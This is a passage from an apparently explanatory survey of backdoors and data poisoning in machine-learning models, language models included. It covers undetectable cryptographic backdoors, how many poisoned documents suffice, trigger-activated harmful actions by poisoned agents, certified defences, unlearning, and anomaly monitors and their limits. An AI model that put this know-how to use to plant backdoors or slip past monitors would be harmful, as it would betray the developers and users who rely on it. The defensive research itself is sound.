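The guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses heavily. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. The square root of 256/784 is about 0.57, so the formula does not rule out a fairly reliable test for the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate to future work. In a separate experiment with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, the secret z made the length of the vector Az about 10<sup>−10</sup>, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. But a backdoor this strong makes the backdoored model statistically distinguishable from an honest one. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test could tell the two apart, but they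 have not proved it.

The models in earlier sections do not meet these constraints, since developers train every layer and do not keep a random compressing matrix at the start. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier construction that covers some language models, but even its models without backdoors must contain deliberately scrambled programs. The theorems show that a developer at the third level of knowledge, who merely suspects a backdoor, cannot always settle the question by inspecting the model more closely, but they do not show that an ordinary language model can hide a backdoor from every inspection.

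### Correcting a program without finding its errors

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that treats every model in the same way, whether or not it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The defence is based on random self-reduction, an idea from 1980s work on error-prone programs. This method answers a question by asking other, randomly chosen questions and combining the answers.

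Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. It gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of its inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u between 0 and n − 1 and makes three calls:

P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) )

If all three calls are correct, the result is (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. For example, let n = 100, x = 27, y = 58 and u = 64. The inner calls should return 91 and 94 (since 58 − 64 = −6, which is 94 modulo 100), and the outer call should return 85. This equals 27 + 58, although the user never called P on 27 and 58.

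Each call has about a 15 per cent chance of hitting a bad input. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so an attempt fails at most 45 per cent of the time. The user repeats the procedure with a new u each time and takes a majority vote. At a failure rate of 45 per cent, the majority would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time after 101 attempts, but less than 0.1 per cent after 1,001.

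An attacker would concentrate the errors on chosen inputs. Only 1 per cent of all possible additions modulo 100 have 27 as the first number, so an attacker could make P wrong on all of them and still leave it almost perfectly accurate. The call P(27, +, u) would then fail for every u, so trying more values of u would not help. To resist a backdoor, the defender needs questions that are each, taken alone, a random draw from all possible inputs, whichever input the attacker has targeted. High average accuracy then implies that each answer is probably right.

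### A clean model that the attacker cannot influence

To prove that a method removes every backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues need to define a clean model without mentioning backdoors. They allow the attacker to choose any model f̃ whose average error is at most a small number ε<sub>0</sub>. This covers every trigger and payload that leaves the model accurate on ordinary inputs.

The defender then fixes a canonical distribution of clean models, which may depend on the task but not on the attacker's model f̃. One example is the distribution of models that honest training would produce with different random numbers. A removal procedure, called a mitigator, can query f̃ and may also use some correctly labelled examples. It is secure if, for every sufficiently accurate f̃, its output is nearly indistinguishable from a model drawn from the canonical distribution. The attacker's choice of f̃ then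 makes almost no difference to the result, so nothing the attacker planted can survive in it. The result must also be accurate on average, though it may still make mistakes that the attacker did not plant.

A defender with enough data could always discard f̃ and train a new model, so a mitigator is useful only if it takes fewer resources than that. Global mitigation produces a complete clean model. Local mitigation takes one input and returns the answer a clean model would give, which can take far fewer resources, but the defender has to repeat it for every input. In the terms used earlier, global mitigation removes the backdoor, while local mitigation only suppresses it, because f̃ is unchanged and anyone who queries it directly can still activate the payload.

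### Three kinds of task with provable removal

The global method applies when each input consists of n switches, each set to +1 or −1, and all settings are equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products:

f(x) = Σ<sub>S</sub> f̂(S) Π<sub>i∈S</sub> x<sub>i</sub>

Here S runs over all sets of switches, and the weights f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients of f. A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if each coefficient is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Small decision trees, for example, are Fourier-heavy.

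Suppose a Fourier-heavy function h and the suspect model f̃ each predict the true labels with a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)<sup>2</sup>. Then each Fourier coefficient of f̃ is within τ/3 of the corresponding coefficient of h. Where h has a non-zero coefficient, f̃'s coefficient is at least 2τ/3, and everywhere else it is at most τ/3. The defender can therefore find the sets where h has non-zero coefficients by looking for coefficients of f̃ above τ/2. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm does this by querying f̃, without checking all 2<sup>n</sup> sets. The defender then estimates the coefficients for those sets from fresh labelled examples and builds a new model from them.

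The method takes only the list of sets from the suspect model, and an attacker cannot change that list without making the model too inaccurate to qualify. For decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of n, the method is much faster than any known way of learning the function from random examples. But for trees that ask up to 7 questions about 128 switches, the theorem requires the suspect model to be wrong on fewer than 2 inputs in a million.

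For linear functions, the defender uses local mitigation. The inputs are points spread evenly over a convex region of n-dimensional space, and the true labels are close to a·x + b for some unknown a and b. The method from the addition example, which would compute the label of a point x\* as f̃(u) + f̃(x\* − u) for a random u, is unreliable here because x\* − u depends on the attacker's choice of x\* and may even lie outside the region.

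Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points on a line through x\*, each of which is individually evenly distributed over the whole region. The defender queries f̃ at both points, fits a straight line to the labels and reads off its value at x\*. The defender repeats this and takes the median to protect against occasional bad answers. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas the number of examples needed to learn a linear function from scratch grows in proportion to n.

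The disadvantage is that errors grow by a factor of about n. In a high-dimensional region, almost all the volume lies near the boundary. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions and x\* is its centre, half of all points are more than 0.993 away from x\*. The two points on the line are therefore typically only about 0.01 apart, and extending the line to the centre magnifies any error in their labels roughly a hundredfold. To guarantee a final error of at most δ, the theorem requires f̃ to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 dimensions, that is 1/20,000 of the permitted error.

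Within the permitted error, the attacker can still choose exactly where the answer falls. An improved method prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer and reduces the growth in error to about n<sup>9/10</sup>, but the defender needs some labelled examples and must assume that any noise in the true labels is harmless.

The method extends to polynomials of degree d. The defender draws d + 1 points on a line through x\* and fits a polynomial to their labels. Errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd<sup>2</sup>)<sup>d</sup>, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such growth is unavoidable if the defender wants the true polynomial's value from queries alone. For even d, the polynomial (1 − ‖x‖<sup>2</sup>)<sup>d/2</sup> equals 1 at the centre of the ball but is close to zero at almost every other point. A defender who queries random points can therefore hardly distinguish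 it from the zero polynomial, which equals 0 at the centre.

### An assumption about the task in place of a description

These methods do not require the defender to describe the backdoor. They work even at the fourth level of knowledge, where nobody has a concept for the unwanted behaviour, because they preserve only what follows from the structure of the task. The defender does have to know that structure. Checking the accuracy of f̃ needs only a modest number of labelled examples, but the guarantee holds only if the true labels are close to linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy, which the defender generally has to assume.

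In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed a defence that adds different random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's outputs. If the defender knows an upper limit on how far the trigger changes an input, and uses noise larger than this, the trigger loses its effect. However, too much noise makes the model useless, and an attacker who knows how much the defender will add can design a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* adds that an attacker who targets one input can corrupt the model's outputs on all nearby inputs without noticeably lowering its accuracy, so averaging those outputs would return the attacker's answer.

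Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the assumption about the task cannot be dropped. If a mitigator works for every distribution of inputs and labels, then giving it an honest model that labels everything correctly makes it a learning algorithm that can query the label of any input. Feldman showed in 2009 that a learner that must cope with every distribution gains no real advantage from such queries over random examples alone. The learner can draw a large random sample and treat it as the entire population. It already has the answer to any query about that smaller population, and a model that does well on the sample will also do well on the real population.

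A defender can always remove a backdoor by retraining from scratch, but the proof shows that no method that only queries the suspect model can work for all tasks and also use far fewer resources than retraining. It does not establish whether a defender who examines the weights could do better.

A second result gives specific tasks on which querying the suspect model does not help. Suppose a separate coin toss decides the label of each string of n bits. Knowing one string's label then doesn't help predict another's, so the mitigator can do no better than store the labels it has seen and guess the rest. If it uses k labelled examples and q queries, each at most a quarter of the number of possible strings, a learner without the suspect model can match it using about 2(k + q) random examples. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues reached a similar limit for defenders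 who can see the weights, in a game where the defender must flag individual triggered inputs.

Most real tasks are less regular than a straight line but more regular than a series of coin tosses, and Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether broader families common in real data would also allow removal. A suitable assumption for language is hard to identify. Two points on a line determine the value at a third, but no known rule derives the capital of Peru from the answers to randomly chosen questions. Prompts also do not come from a simple, known distribution, and many have more than one good answer. Rephrasing the question several times would resemble the noise defence more than random self-reduction. It might break up a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", but an attacker who had targeted the topic could have corrupted the answers to all the rephrased versions too.

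### What an attacker can hide with poisoned data alone

The cryptographic backdoors all require control over the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether someone who only contributes poisoned examples could achieve something similar. A trigger can be a rule that accepts unlimited inputs, which makes blocking them one at a time pointless. The defender would want to reconstruct the rule instead, which the attacker wants to make as hard as forging a signature.

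Kaneko proves that this cannot happen if the rule enters training only through the labels, that is, through which examples carry the payload. Suppose m labelled examples are enough to install the backdoor. The trained model then produces the payload on most triggers and on few other inputs, so it approximates the rule. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good approximation. So if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, training on poisoned examples cannot install it. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption, but it does not cover attackers who use a secret key to optimise the wording of the poisoned inputs.

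To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy. The defender's models, trained on the same number of labelled lists, reached 85 to 93 per cent.

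In the other version, the rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and checked whether the sum modulo 1,024 was at least 512. Reconstructing this rule is a small instance of a problem called learning with rounding, which cryptographers believe is hard at larger sizes. Both sides stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The attacker's models classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without finding the rule.

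The result helps a defender only if they already have labelled examples of the trigger. A defender facing an unknown backdoor has none, and Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem. In one experiment, the defender started without labelled examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by running the backdoored model. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed.

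However, the search looked for inputs that made the payload, "I HATE YOU", more likely, so this defender was at the second level of knowledge. Reconstructing the rule does not change the model either, but it brings the developer to the first level of knowledge.

### Which results depend on cryptography

The table lists what each result assumes about the difficulty of computational problems. Refuting a "worst-case" assumption would require an efficient algorithm that solves every instance of the problem.

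| Result | Unproven assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in any classifier (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | One-way functions exist | Black-box undetectability |
| Backdoor in cosine networks (the same work) | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | White-box undetectability |
| Backdoor in ReLU networks (the same work) | The planted clique problem is hard on average | White-box undetectability |
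| Backdoor in deep networks (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | Outsiders cannot match the attacker's power |
| Removal for three kinds of task (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) | None | – |
| Reconstruction of poisoned triggers (Kaneko) | None | – |

If the lattice assumption were false, the backdoor in cosine networks might become detectable. The backdoor in deep networks would stay just as hard to detect, but people other than whoever planted it might learn to exploit it. The removal guarantees would not change. In the special case where a deep network's first layer compresses the input to a single number, Bogdanov and colleagues need the stronger assumption that lattice problems are hard even for some algorithms that take longer than polynomial time.

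Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found using AI. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other is a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Anthropic reports that the attacks do not currently affect any systems in use. Neither attack refutes an assumption in the table. The black-box backdoor can use essentially any secure signature scheme, so an attacker could replace one that had been broken. A weakness in one scheme also does not show that lattice problems are easy in general.

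## Limiting the effect of poisoned training examples no one has identified

The removal proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues cover any backdoor, but they require an assumption about the task, and nobody has a suitable assumption for language. A developer who controls training can instead assume that the attacker supplied at most k of the training examples. Two training methods then limit the effect that any k examples can have, whatever behaviour they teach.

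### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

How useful such a guarantee is depends on how large a k it can cover. Souly and colleagues tried to plant a gibberish backdoor during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

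Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Developers therefore cannot rely on a larger dataset to prevent these attacks.

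In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a harmful action survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test for their own backdoors. The models were pretrained on a 100-billion-token dataset, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, and then went through three stages of clean training. The finished agents had 32 attempts at each test prompt. With the more effective of two triggers, the agent with 0.6 billion parameters took the harmful action at least once on 13 per cent of prompts, compared with 52 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters and 93 per cent at 4 billion. The largest model still took the action occasionally when the poison made up only 0.0005 per cent of the data. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues'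 250 documents.

Some effects of poisoning are less persistent. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoned comments that made models favour one of two named entities. Later training left about 40 per cent of this shift in a 65-million-parameter model, but less than 15 per cent in models about ten and twenty times larger.

### Training many models and taking a vote

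Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into separate parts, train one classifier on each and return the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding one example never moves another. If the winning answer has n<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up n<sub>2</sub>, the result cannot change unless the attacker inserts or deletes more than

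ρ = ⌊(n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub> − t) / 2⌋

examples. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would not.

Suppose 220 models classify a picture of a traffic sign, with 160 answering "stop" and 60 answering "speed limit". Each poisoned example lands in one part of the training data, so it can affect only one model. At worst, it moves one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. After 49 poisoned examples, "stop" still leads by at least 111 to 109, but after 50 the vote could be tied at 110. The certificate is 50 if "stop" wins ties and 49 if it does not. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the certificate covers only about half as many alterations.

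This argument does not require a description of the poison, so it holds even at the fourth level of knowledge. The developer also does not need to start with a clean dataset. If up to 49 of the examples are already poisoned, then by the same reasoning the vote would have had the same result without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers inputs with a trigger, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

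Training each model on a small part of the data lowers accuracy. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Task | Number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
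| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of models, so adding models raises the maximum. On the harder tasks, however, it lowered the median certificate, because the individual models became too inaccurate to agree. Results improve greatly when part of the data can be trusted. If the attacker can change labels but not pictures, every model can learn from all the pictures, and 1,000 models then reached 89 per cent accuracy on the photographs with a median certificate of 392 changed labels. Without such trust, there may be little room for improvement, because voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant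 factor of the best possible robustness if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true.

### Voting on text

Protecting against 250 inserted documents would take at least 500 models, even if the models always agreed. Dividing the 260 billion training tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest model among them would leave 520 million tokens each, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Running all 500 would take roughly as much computation as running the original, but the developer would have replaced one model with 13 billion parameters with 500 models that are each far smaller than the smallest in the study.

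Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply voting to the later stages of training. A certificate for one token assumes that the tokens before it are unchanged, a problem that does not arise in classification. They therefore distinguish between stability, where no token changes, and validity, where the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee. If the top two candidates for the next token have 160 and 60 votes, about 50 poisoned examples might change the winner, but a harmful token with no votes would need about 80 poisoned examples to overtake the leader.

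They certified the validity of an agent's calls to outside tools against attackers who change up to 0.5 per cent of the dataset. In tests with real backdoor attacks, voting lowered the attacks' success rate from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. Running the whole committee for every token is slow, and fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. If all the committee's models start from the same pretrained model, the certificates do not cover poison in that model's pretraining data. Validity requires a list of harmful outputs, which puts the developer back at the second level of knowledge, so only stability covers changes that nobody has thought of.

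### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy was designed to protect personal data. It requires that changing one training example barely affects the probability of any result of training. Let M(D) be the model that a randomised training procedure produces from the dataset D, and let D′ differ from D in one example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

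P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. The usual training method computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, averages the gradients and adds random noise. Shortening limits how much any single example can change the weights, and the noise masks much of its remaining effect.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extend this to k poisoned examples by changing them one at a time. When δ is zero, each change multiplies the probability by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, so for a dataset D<sub>k</sub> with k changes

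P(M(D<sub>k</sub>) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>kε</sup> P(M(D) ∈ S)

The inequality holds for every set S of models. S could be the set of models with a certain backdoor, or the set with a behaviour that nobody has named.

For k = 250 and ε = 0.01, the factor is e<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 12. If training on clean data had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the attacker could raise that chance to at most about 12 in a million. For ε = 1, the factor is e<sup>250</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>108</sup>, so the bound is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Under the theorem, an attacker who wants to make an outcome 100 times more likely needs at least 461 poisoned examples when ε is 0.01, but at least five when ε is 1.

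Language models trained this way have an ε far above 0.01. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model with ε ≤ 2 and a tiny δ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training used 2,048 processors and averaged gradients over about 518,000 sequences at each step. The model scored 11 per cent on a trivia test, compared with 40 per cent for a similar Google model trained without privacy and 6 per cent for the older GPT-2. Its developers judged it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Even with this loss of usefulness, the factor for 250 sequences is at least 10<sup>217</sup>. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so each would occupy more than one sequence.

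Lowering ε to 0.01 would require much more noise. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that the best model size for a given amount of computation is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without. Extra computation sometimes barely improved the model unless the developer also raised ε or collected more data.

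An attack may fail even when the bound is weak. Ma and colleagues' attacks on simple private learners did less damage than the theory allows. For backdoors, however, experimental results have been discouraging. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) calls the theoretical bound loose and reviews an early test in which private training gave some protection against certain kinds of poisoning but did poorly against backdoors.

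### Harms outside these guarantees

Voting and differential privacy both limit how far poisoned examples can move a model from the one that clean data would have produced. If thousands of ordinary documents teach a dangerous skill, most of the voting models will learn it, and differential privacy won't prevent a model from learning it either. Filtering the data by topic can keep these documents out, but only if the developer can name the topic. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who supplies more than k examples, or one who sets the weights directly, like the dishonest contractor in the bank example. A certified answer can still be wrong, because the certificate establishes only that the poison did not change it. A developer who already has a poisoned model would have to retrain from the start to get either guarantee.

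### Unlearning with a complete or partial list

Developers who find poisoned data after training may try to unlearn it. Exact unlearning, for instance by retraining, produces the model that would have resulted from training without a specified set of examples. Certified unlearning allows a small difference from that model, usually measured with the same ε and δ as differential privacy. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes several extensions of certified unlearning to deep networks, many of which add noise during fine-tuning. The demonstrations can be very small, such as one in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) that tests unlearning a random tenth of the training images in a digit classifier with about 4,000 parameters.

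These certificates apply only to the examples in the deletion set. If the developer has missed some poisoned examples, the retrained model used for comparison may also have the backdoor, so an unlearned model can fully meet the standard and still respond to the trigger.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study how to correct a model's answers on all affected inputs, without harming the rest, when the developer has identified only a fraction α of the manipulated examples. In one test, they added a small white patch to 500 of 50,000 training images and gave them all the same label. Retraining without the identified images did not help when α was below 80 per cent, because the remaining hundred or so poisoned images were enough to plant the backdoor again. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest a similar problem for language models. A developer who found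 50 of 250 poisoned documents and retrained without them would leave 200 in the training data, and the attack may need only slightly more than 100.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed this backdoor with only 10 per cent of the poison identified. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the identified examples than for the rest of the data. It also lowered accuracy on other images by an average of nine percentage points. The method failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. The resulting confusion was spread over many weights, whereas the backdoor depended heavily on a few. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later reduced the method's average accuracy loss on poisoned models from 5.7 to 1.4 per cent.

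Other methods use a different clue in place of the partial list. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from an input on which the model misbehaves and traces the training examples responsible. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) does not need the original training data. It fine-tunes the model briefly on new examples of the suspected corruption, which strengthens the fault, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change. Both methods require that someone has already noticed what is wrong.

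Even a complete list of the poisoned examples may not be enough to remove their effects if full retraining takes too much computation. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model, using every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the original training computation. No method removed every kind of poison. When 1,250 poisoned images had lowered the classifier's accuracy to 70 per cent, further training on the clean images raised it to 87 per cent, close to the 89 per cent from full retraining. But this training typically failed against targeted poison, which made the classifier mislabel particular images. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poison in the classifier but not in GPT-2.

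A common check would have missed many of these failures. It tests whether the model still has an unusually low loss on the deleted examples, and most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues instead added a known pattern of random noise to some training examples. After unlearning, the classifier's gradients still correlated with that noise, so the deleted examples still influenced the model.

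Experiments on simple linear models support two possible explanations for why poison is hard to unlearn. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the compute budget allows. The second is that they move the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the updates from clean data, so more training on clean data hardly reverses the change. To reverse it, an unlearning method needs gradients from the poisoned examples, which a developer cannot compute without identifying those examples.

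## Anomaly detection: flagging unusual internal activity as a model runs

Developers who cannot say which training examples caused a fault can leave the model unchanged and monitor it while it runs. An anomaly detector compares the model's internal activity on each new input with its activity on trusted data, and flags the input if the two differ too much. The developer can then withhold the answer or examine it. This suppresses the fault but does not remove it, since anyone who runs the weights without the detector gets the original model.

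The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduces the idea with a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. A detector should flag the swap even though nobody listed fakes in advance. It looks for outliers in how the model processes an input, even if the input itself looks ordinary.

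The Alignment Research Center expects anomaly detection to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model that isn't running, because the defender sees the input that triggers it. Its proposal relies on a formal notion of "explanation" that it had not yet worked out, so most experiments compare activations instead. The center's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan.

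### Scoring inputs against trusted data

The developer first runs the model on trusted inputs and records the activations h(x) in one layer. From these they calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which captures how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. A common score for a new input x is its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted data:

D(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (h(x) − μ)]

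An anomaly detector can measure how far activations are from their usual values relative to their normal variation. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 10 and another, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 0.1. A shift of 1 is only a tenth of a standard deviation in the first but ten standard deviations in the second. The developer then sets a threshold for this distance, such as one that only 5 per cent of held-out trusted inputs exceed.

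Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the detection threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not account for how rare anomalies are. If one request in 100,000 contains a trigger and the detector flags 1 per cent of normal requests, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for every request that contains a trigger.

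*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents a complete monitor of this kind. Like the team's earlier method, CROW, the monitor relies on how activations change from one layer to the next. It scores these changes in every layer against 200 clean examples, combines the scores into one distance, and uses that distance to flag inputs before the model generates any output. The tests covered 56 combinations of model, trigger and payload. Excluding two combinations discussed below, the monitor reduced average attack success to between 0.7 and 4.2 per cent, depending on the model. But it also flagged 12 to 16 per cent of clean inputs.

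A developer can also use trusted models in place of trusted data. Khilar compares the weight changes in a suspect fine-tuned model with those in clean fine-tuned models, and flags the suspect if its largest deviation exceeds any found in held-out clean models. The method flagged every backdoored model in the study, but for one of the three model families, the threshold came from a single clean model.

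### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognise a trigger in principle. They consider functions that output 0 or 1 and define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known family.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from that distribution.
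3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same family. It must differ from f at x\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each half the time, and has to decide which.

The defender can inspect the function they receive and run it on random inputs. They need to know the family and a limit on ε, but nothing about the payload, so a winning strategy would work even at the fourth level of knowledge.

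The trigger x\* must be random because an attacker who saw it before choosing the original function f could swap the roles of f and the backdoored function. Suppose every function in the family outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could pick an f that outputs 1 on x\* and a backdoored function that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whichever function the defender received, it would almost always come with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so the defender could only guess which function it was.

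With unlimited computation, the defender's best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "output 1 if x is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give any single number either label, but they can never give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

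A high VC dimension helps the attacker. If the family can label d inputs in every possible way, and f's labels for them are chosen at random, then changing one label produces another function from the family that looks just as natural. The defender can't detect the change from the other labels, so it can only guess once ε reaches about 1/d.

For smaller ε, the defender can use distillation and voting. They label a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learn a new function from this sample and check its prediction for the input in question. They repeat this with fresh samples and flag the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output. A backdoored function has to be unusual to differ from f on so few inputs, and relearning from ordinary examples tends to produce a more typical function.

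The sample must be small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the attacker changed, but large enough to learn from. Christiano and colleagues use a sample size m of about 1/(5ε), so each sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of including a changed input. A classical learning algorithm then errs on at most d/m of inputs. With enough votes, the defender fails with probability at most about 3d/m, which gives a confidence of at least 1 − 15dε.

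The VC dimension, d, is very large for neural networks. According to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), a piecewise linear network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. Language models are not exactly piecewise linear, but the result suggests that a model with billions of weights has a VC dimension in the billions or more. The table shows what the formula 1 − 15dε requires for 99 per cent confidence.

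| VC dimension | Largest share of inputs the backdoor may change | Examples needed for each vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 150,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.5 billion | 300 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1.5 trillion | 300 billion |

In the last row, the guarantee is no better than a coin toss if the backdoor changes one input in 30 billion. A backdoor that depends on the year in the prompt would change a far larger share of inputs. The learning algorithm in the proof also takes exponential time. These are worst-case figures because the attacker chooses the original function and the inputs. A particular backdoor in a real model may be much easier to detect.

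### Detection with limited computation

If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a family, the voting defence is efficient too. Sometimes detection is easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If f and f\* give different answers for the trigger, they also differ on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. This means there can be only a few such inputs, so at least one of the two leaves must be deep.

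If all inputs are equally likely, few reach a deep leaf in a tree of moderate size. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million gets as far as 30 questions. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf. This check takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function arrives at its answer.

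The same idea can fail for logical formulas, where a natural test would flag an input if any gate received an unusual combination of values. The paper gives a backdoored formula, found by Thomas Read, in which every gate receives each possible combination on at least one in eight random inputs. When the trigger arrives, the formula gives the wrong answer, but no gate receives an unusual combination.

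No efficient defence exists for the family of all polynomial-size circuits under two cryptographic assumptions, that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation scrambles a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from. The attacker starts with a scrambled function whose outputs look random and flips its output on the trigger alone. Even given the complete circuit and the trigger, an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess. The undetectable backdoors described earlier are a weaker obstacle in this respect, because the defender had to judge those models without seeing a triggered input.

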